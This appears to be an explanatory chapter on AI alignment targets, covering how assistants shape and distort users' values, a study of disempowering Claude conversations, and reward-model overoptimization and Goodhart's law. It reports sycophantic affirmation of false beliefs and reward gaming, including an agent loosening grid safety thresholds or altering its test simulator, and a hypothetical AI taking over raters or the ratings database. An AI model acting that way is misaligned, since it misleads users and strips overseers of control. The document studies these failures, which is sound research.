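Using one person's reflection on everyone's behalf also makes the proposal depend heavily on choosing the right person, and developers would have to choose before any reflection began. One reader of *Formalizing value extrapolation* asked what would happen if the system emulated Hitler. Another asked what would happen if the emulated people concluded that they should be selfish. They might then direct the AI system to serve the emulations instead of the biological humans who had set up the process.

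### Preferences that an AI system has shaped

Reflection usually starts from a person's present values, and an AI system may have influenced those. Suppose the charity's manager has spent two years using an assistant that describes every program in terms of people reached per dollar, because briefings like that got good ratings. When she started, she would have dropped the headcount rule after some thought. Now the rule seems obvious to her, and she would keep it however long she reflected. If the assistant aimed at her reflective approval, it could get it by recommending the wells, even though it had helped to produce the values behind that approval.

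Developers could start the reflection from the values she held two years ago. That would remove the effect of the assistant's habit, but also anything good she had learned since. If the assistant had taught her about groundwater and she now cared about people who will need it later, she would presumably want to keep that concern.

Developers could instead tell the labeler how her view came about and see whether she still held it. If she then rejected the headcount rule, correcting her beliefs would have been enough. But she might accept the history and keep the rule, just as people usually keep their religion or politics even when they know they got them from their parents. Developers would then have to say which influences are legitimate, which is the same problem as deciding which arguments manipulate people.

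Sharma and colleagues take the firmer position that values are personal and people have to discover them for themselves, so an assistant that replaces a user's value judgments with its own risks disempowering her, even if this is meant to help. They accept some deference, since adults can reasonably choose to rely on someone else's judgment. They object when the person ends up with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't reflect her own values.

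The effect could grow through training. If the manager's ratings are used to train the next model, that model will learn to encourage her new preference for headcounts in other people.

### What users of Claude approved of and regretted

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of such influence in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, take over her value judgments or take over decisions that depend on her values. Severe ratings were most common for distorting beliefs, at about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%). The model found moderate or severe potential for at least one of these three kinds of influence in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development.

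Claude rarely invented the false beliefs, and more often agreed emphatically with something the user already suspected or claimed to know what a third person was thinking. Users usually asked for this. In the conversations about values, they asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and seldom challenged the answer.

The evidence on approval comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers compared the thumbs-up rate in each category with the rate in the whole sample.

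| What the classifier found in the conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions | Above baseline for all three |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above baseline |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgment that was not her own | Well below baseline |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | Well below baseline |

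The pattern for potential distortion held in every subject area, so it isn't just a result of people rating some topics more generously. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply. People who come looking for agreement may also be generous raters in general. The result shows that users did not avoid these conversations or mark them down, but it doesn't show that they liked them because of the distortion.

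When a user holds a false belief, the gap between her rating and her informed approval is fairly clear. A user who thinks a neighbor is spying on her would presumably not approve of Claude confirming it if she knew the neighbor wasn't. The gap is less clear when a user hands over a decision. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may be avoiding a choice she ought to make herself, or she may sincerely prefer to leave the wording to something that writes better.

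They also tested whether selecting answers with a preference model, a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, would make disempowering replies more common. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such replies, generated 32 answers to each and picked the answer the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering replies. So this preference model did not favor them the way the thumbs ratings seemed to, but it did little to reduce them either. The classifier that judged the answers was noisy, and its label sometimes changed when an answer merely added a phrase such as "but you know best."

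In a small number of the 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had already come to harm. In about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it, some immediately. A typical comment was "it wasn't me". In about 50 other cases, people had come to believe elaborate falsehoods, such as that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, yet most still held the belief.

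Comparing these two groups can't show that people regret sending messages more than accepting false beliefs. The researchers identified harmful actions partly by whether the user expressed regret, so a user who was happy with a message she had sent would usually not appear in the first group. They identified false beliefs by signs that the user had accepted them, which selects people who have no regrets yet.

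Regret also mixes new facts with reflection. Suppose a woman sends an angry message that Claude wrote, and her partner blocks her. She now knows how he reacted, and if he had apologized instead, she might have been pleased with the same words. Her regret is then a judgment made with hindsight, like the ratings that shoppers gave after learning whether their television met their needs. The comment "it wasn't me" suggests instead that the message didn't express what she valued, whatever its effect. Regret that comes before any reply also suggests this, though it could just be nerves. Researchers could separate new facts from reflection by asking people about a message before the reply arrives, or by comparing senders whose messages went well with senders whose messages went badly, but they can't do either with transcripts of single conversations.

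The absence of regret proves even less. A person who still believes that a dead relative is stalking her sees nothing to regret. Someone who changes her mind a week later has no particular reason to tell Claude, and the researchers would not have connected the two conversations if she had. They detected no case in the 1.5 million conversations in which a user had actually adopted value judgments that were not her own, but they warn against concluding that there were none. Someone whose values had been changed by a conversation could think carefully about the change, endorse it and give the conversation a thumbs-up. She might not express any regret in an interview years later either.

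## How far the targets diverge when they are optimized

Two targets can agree on nearly every training example and still lead to very different results once a system searches for the highest-scoring option. Training examples are mostly ordinary cases, so they show how often the targets disagree on average. But a search favors options with high scores, including some that score highly only because the rater overrated them. Researchers measure the damage as *regret*, the value a system loses by picking the best option under one target instead of the best under another.

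### Many small errors and one large one

Suppose a system can write 1,000 briefings whose true value to the charity follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A labeler's rating equals the true value plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5. She would prefer the worse of two random briefings about 15% of the time. But the briefing she rates highest of the 1,000 has an expected true value of about 2.9, compared with about 3.2 for the best one.

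The general formula for this case appears in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). If true values average zero, the expected value of an option with rating $r$ is

$$E[V \mid r] = r \cdot \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2} = 0.8\,r$$

where $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations of the value and the error. The top briefing has a rating of about 3.6, so it will disappoint her a little. But a higher rating always means a higher expected value, so a longer search still helps.

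Suppose instead that the ratings are exactly right for 999 options in every 1,000. The remaining option is worth −10 but gets a rating of 5, higher than almost any other. It might be a briefing that recommends drilling into an aquifer contaminated with arsenic and omits the test results. The average error is 0.015 points, compared with 0.4 in the first example. A training set of 100 random options would include no harmful options about 90% of the time, while a search over 10,000 would almost certainly pick one.

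| Options searched | Chance of finding the harmful option | Expected value of the top-rated option, many small errors | Expected value of the top-rated option, one large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 3% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.9 | −5.1 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 3.4 | −10.0 |

### Approximation and generalization

According to Goodhart's law, when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth tells Tyre that the law is about generalization, not approximation. He means that a rating can safely be a little off, as long as the error is small everywhere.

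A short proof supports Wentworth. If no rating differs from the true value by more than $C$, choosing the top-rated option loses at most $2C$ compared with choosing the best one. The best option's rating is at most $C$ below its value. The top-rated option has at least as high a rating, and its value is at most $C$ below that rating. In the second example, one option in 1,000 breaks the limit of $C$, which is enough to ruin the result. Wentworth concedes that large errors can matter less among options that rank near the bottom on both rating and true value, since a system has little reason to choose them.

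Tyre was not convinced at first. When he was 20, he tried to read as many pages a day as possible and drifted toward light, easy books. Such books are ordinary, so page count seemed to him to be simply a poor approximation. But it may have been a fair guide among the books he would otherwise have read, and it failed on the books he started choosing because of the target. What counts as "everywhere" depends on which options the optimizer can choose, and a more capable system has more options.

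### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Before a system optimizes one reward function in place of another, it would help to know whether the two are close enough. Subtracting their scores doesn't show this, because the size of the difference doesn't reveal whether they rank policies the same way. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes the scores a lot but leaves the ranking the same. If all the scores are very small, flipping their signs barely changes them but reverses the ranking.

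*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) compares distance measures that first remove differences that don't affect the ranking. An earlier measure, EPIC, removes some of these differences and then computes $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. In the first example, the rating and the true value have a correlation of 0.89, so their distance is 0.23 on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (opposites).

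STARC measures also take into account how the environment responds to actions, and they come with a guarantee about regret. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ under the first reward function, $R_1$. If the second function, $R_2$, ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R_1, R_2)$$

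where $d$ is the STARC distance and $U$ is a constant for the environment. There is a matching lower bound, so if the distance is large, some change of policy that $R_2$ favors will be costly under $R_1$. In 49,152 comparisons in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.78 with regret and a comparable STARC measure had 0.86. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), almost all pairs of reward functions have a STARC distance close to 0.5, which means they are roughly unrelated.

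Developers can't use these measures to compare a reward model with human values, because they would need human values written as a function. Even when both functions are available, estimates of the distance between them can be poor. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two functions whose true distance was 0, and 1.71 between two opposite functions (this version of the measure can go above 1). The estimates put the pairs in the right order but greatly exaggerated the smaller distance.

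Developers usually test a reward model on human labels held out from its training. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts the best accuracy on such labels at 60 to 75% in practice. Skalse and colleagues point out that this test covers only the situations in the data, while optimization moves the policy to other situations. In the second example, making the harmful option ten times rarer would cut the average error tenfold, but a large enough search would still find it. A small enough average error does give a guarantee if the data include every option often enough. Fluri and colleagues proved general versions of both points in 2024.

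### When extreme errors are common

In the first example, a longer search kept helping because very large errors were extremely rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if very large values are much more common than that, as with stock returns. Formally, the chance that the error exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors in a reward model can make the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model ineffective. Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average reward by at least 10, but its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model is only about 0.08 nats. For comparison, picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of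 about 5.9 nats. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats. So with heavy tails, a policy can stay very close to the starting model and get a very high reward without being any more useful.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the penalty lets the true value grow without limit. The scores of two fairly small open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

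The error in a rating is more likely to depend on the true value than to be independent of it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies errors that depend on the true value. In one of its cases, the largest errors tend to occur where the true value is lowest. Optimizing the rating then drives the true value toward zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. Doubling the required rating divides the expected true value by 4 with one setting of the tail and by 16 with a lighter tail.

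The charity briefings could easily show this kind of dependence, because a false figure of $30 a person inflates the rating more when the wells really cost more. A reader of Wentworth and Tyre's dialogue objects more broadly to describing a rating as true value plus error. Far from the training examples, the rating may have almost nothing to do with the value, and then the "error" is just the difference between the two.

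### What researchers have measured

Gao and colleagues gave the first careful measurements in 2022, using GPT-3 models. Human labels were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model played the labeler, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. As a policy optimized a small model's score, the gold score rose and then fell. They called this *overoptimization*. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

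$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first formula is for picking the best of $n$ answers (best-of-$n$), and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. If the formulas held that far, a policy would lose its entire gain at 4 times the KL divergence where the gain peaks with best-of-$n$, and at about 7.4 times with reinforcement learning. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem.

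Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, because value always rises with the rating under the formula for the first example. Gao and colleagues mostly blame reward models that learn a rule such as "longer is better" and apply it beyond the lengths where it was true. Lambert's textbook distinguishes this from overfitting, because the policy does earn higher scores on new requests, but the score isn't quite what people wanted. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) gives an extreme example. Asked for a company that gives back to the community, an over-optimized model repeated phrases about ensuring compliance and integrity. Its response scored 7.1 on the reward model and −0.9 on the gold reward model.

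A more recent study measures how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

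where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The limit on $K$ should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Even 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the theoretical ceiling on the gain by only about 37%, assuming that every comparison is relevant to every request. The formula fitted the experiments well, including those in which a third of the labels were wrong at random. But the theory assumes that the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed, so it has no place for a rare disaster like the one in the second example.

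True reward also does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes cases where it improves throughout, declines from the start, or declines and then recovers. Average quality can also hide a problem that is getting worse. In a study of robots that learn from a visual reward model, *CriticHack* (2026) treats the growth of a particular failure and the fall in overall quality as two stages of the same process. In the second example, too, the average result improves from 1.4 to 1.7 between 10 and 30 options, while the chance of the harmful option triples.

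These experiments measure how far a reward model diverges from the source of its labels. The experiments leave out the further gap between the labels and what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If the gold model scored answers as if the wells cost $30 a person, a reward model that matched those scores perfectly would show no overoptimization.

### What each target leads to at the extreme

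Wentworth considers a powerful system that has finished training and now pursues its own concept of the process that produced its ratings. Its behavior depends on which part of that process the concept refers to. If the concept refers to a hypothetical person who looks at a few snapshots of the world and gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the system stages perfect scenes wherever the cameras point and does anything with the rest of the world. If it refers to the actual raters, the system locks them into suits that press the thumbs-up button. If it refers to the place where software stores the ratings, the system takes over the software and fills the database with thumbs-up. Wentworth thinks the database would be the luckier case, though the system might then cover the universe with databases.

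All of these outcomes could happen without a well that works, but they require a system that can act on the world. A model that can only write two-page briefings cannot put anyone in a suit. The most it can do to raise its rating is write a very persuasive briefing, so the targets diverge less for that model than for an agent with money and machines.

A system that pursued informed approval would gain nothing from staged scenes, because the labeler would disapprove if she knew they were staged. But it would also apply her headcount rule in every case. If it could send ten million people a tip that saves each of them a few seconds, the rule would favor the tip over the wells, because the tip helps 10,000,000 people and the wells help 6,000. If the labeler would find that absurd, headcount is not quite what she values, and a system that inferred it from her ratings has learned the wrong target.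 Optimizing her reflective approval would avoid this mistake but could still empty every aquifer whose future users she would never consider.

A system that pursued human values would have no such gap if its concept of them was right. Wentworth thinks that a system truly aimed at even a rough human concept of happiness might turn out all right. But nobody can observe informed approval, reflective approval or human values directly, so a system has to optimize its estimate of them. A rare, large error in that estimate would do the same damage as one in the ratings.

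### Whether many examples can bound a concept

Tyre replies that enough varied examples might rule out such an error. He imagines giving an AI system a trillion examples of happy situations, such as picnics and good books on rainy days, along with edge cases and near misses, such as going camping and hating it. The system wouldn't learn exactly his concept of happiness, but he doesn't have an exact concept either. He compares the task to bounding a volume instead of hitting a point. He would probably be fine with the system deciding that people should live as computer emulations, but he would be horrified if it filled the world with beings that acted happy and felt nothing. He hopes that a trillion examples would constrain every dimension that matters and leave only harmless ones free.

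Wentworth answers that an unclear concept may be several distinct ones. If Alice wants a "flurgle" but doesn't know whether that means a chair, a petunia or a volcano, a petunia may not be what she wants. Tyre replies that a million rounds of twenty questions would narrow it down. That reply is reasonable if Alice can recognize what she wants when she sees it.

Even a very large number of examples can't rule out failures. If a trillion random examples contain none, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that failures make up less than about three in a trillion cases. A 100-word text that draws on 1,000 different words can take $10^{300}$ forms, so a great many of them could still be failures. More examples also can't separate features that always occur together, such as looking happy and being conscious. Tyre could write a story about someone who looks happy but feels nothing and label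 it bad, but a labeler watching a video couldn't tell the difference. His proposal therefore depends on the system generalizing as people would, as well as on the number of examples.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about people's preferences a fixed objective must contain to be safe in the hands of a very capable agent. Under their assumptions, the amount is at least

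$$\frac{1}{p}\, D\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar\sigma\big)$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the lowest acceptable average value, and $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the value obtained by optimizing the best objective chosen without knowing people's preferences. $D$ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with those probabilities, and $p$ is the chance that a capable agent can bring about the most attainable outcome. If $p$ is small, the objective has to cover many alternatives, because the first safe outcome it lists will usually be out of reach.

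With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.01$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. A trillion yes-or-no labels could carry up to a trillion bits, so Tyre's examples would easily pass this test. But for a realistic coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the objective might need millions or billions of them. A million terabytes is 8 million times what a trillion labels can carry.

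This larger figure assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes that all have the same value, and argue that grouping helps little if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. Their argument is doubtful for a group as broad as "people are alive and free to run their own lives", because a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in it. With $p$ close to 1, the minimum falls to about 2 bits. But the outcomes in such a broad group would also have to be about equally good, which is close to what Tyre hopes. The theorem shows how much depends on this assumption, but not whether it is true. Pretraining could also supply much of the information.

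### How much limits and corrections help

Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, no matter how little information an objective can carry, some objective within that limit does better than acting with no information if it is optimized by some limited amount. The result doesn't determine how much optimization is right. In the second example, the best search covers about 30 options. It would cover about 6 if the harmful option were worth −100 instead of −10, and about 2,000 if the harmful option were still worth −10 but 100 times rarer. A developer who has never seen the harmful option can't know which of these applies.

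Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for distance from the starting model worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) instead uses several reward models together. This can catch an answer that only one of them overrates, but models trained on the same labels will share the labelers' mistakes.

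Fresh feedback can correct the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. Ten rounds would add about $2.3\,\beta d$, and a hundred would add twice that. The estimate assumes that every round behaves like the first. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to reward apologies. It proposes using the policy's internal activations to update the reward model continually, so that the policy can't keep exploiting a fixed pattern.

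Correcting failures one at a time may take many rounds. Suppose the harmful options in the second example came in 20 kinds, each making up one option in 20,000. After developers had found and removed ten kinds, a search over 10,000 options would still include a harmful one 99% of the time. With only one kind left, the search would include a harmful option 39% of the time. Marklund and colleagues make the same point about an agent that manages a power grid and is rewarded for fewer outages. The agent could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns or alter the simulator that tests its code. Developers can forbid either trick once they know about it, but they can't list every trick in advance.

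New labels also can't correct a mistake that the labelers share. Someone has to discover the harm from the wells while the decision is still reversible. A charity can fund a different program next year, but a depleted aquifer takes longer to refill. In two of Wentworth's three outcomes, the raters would also have lost control of the ratings they needed to correct the system.
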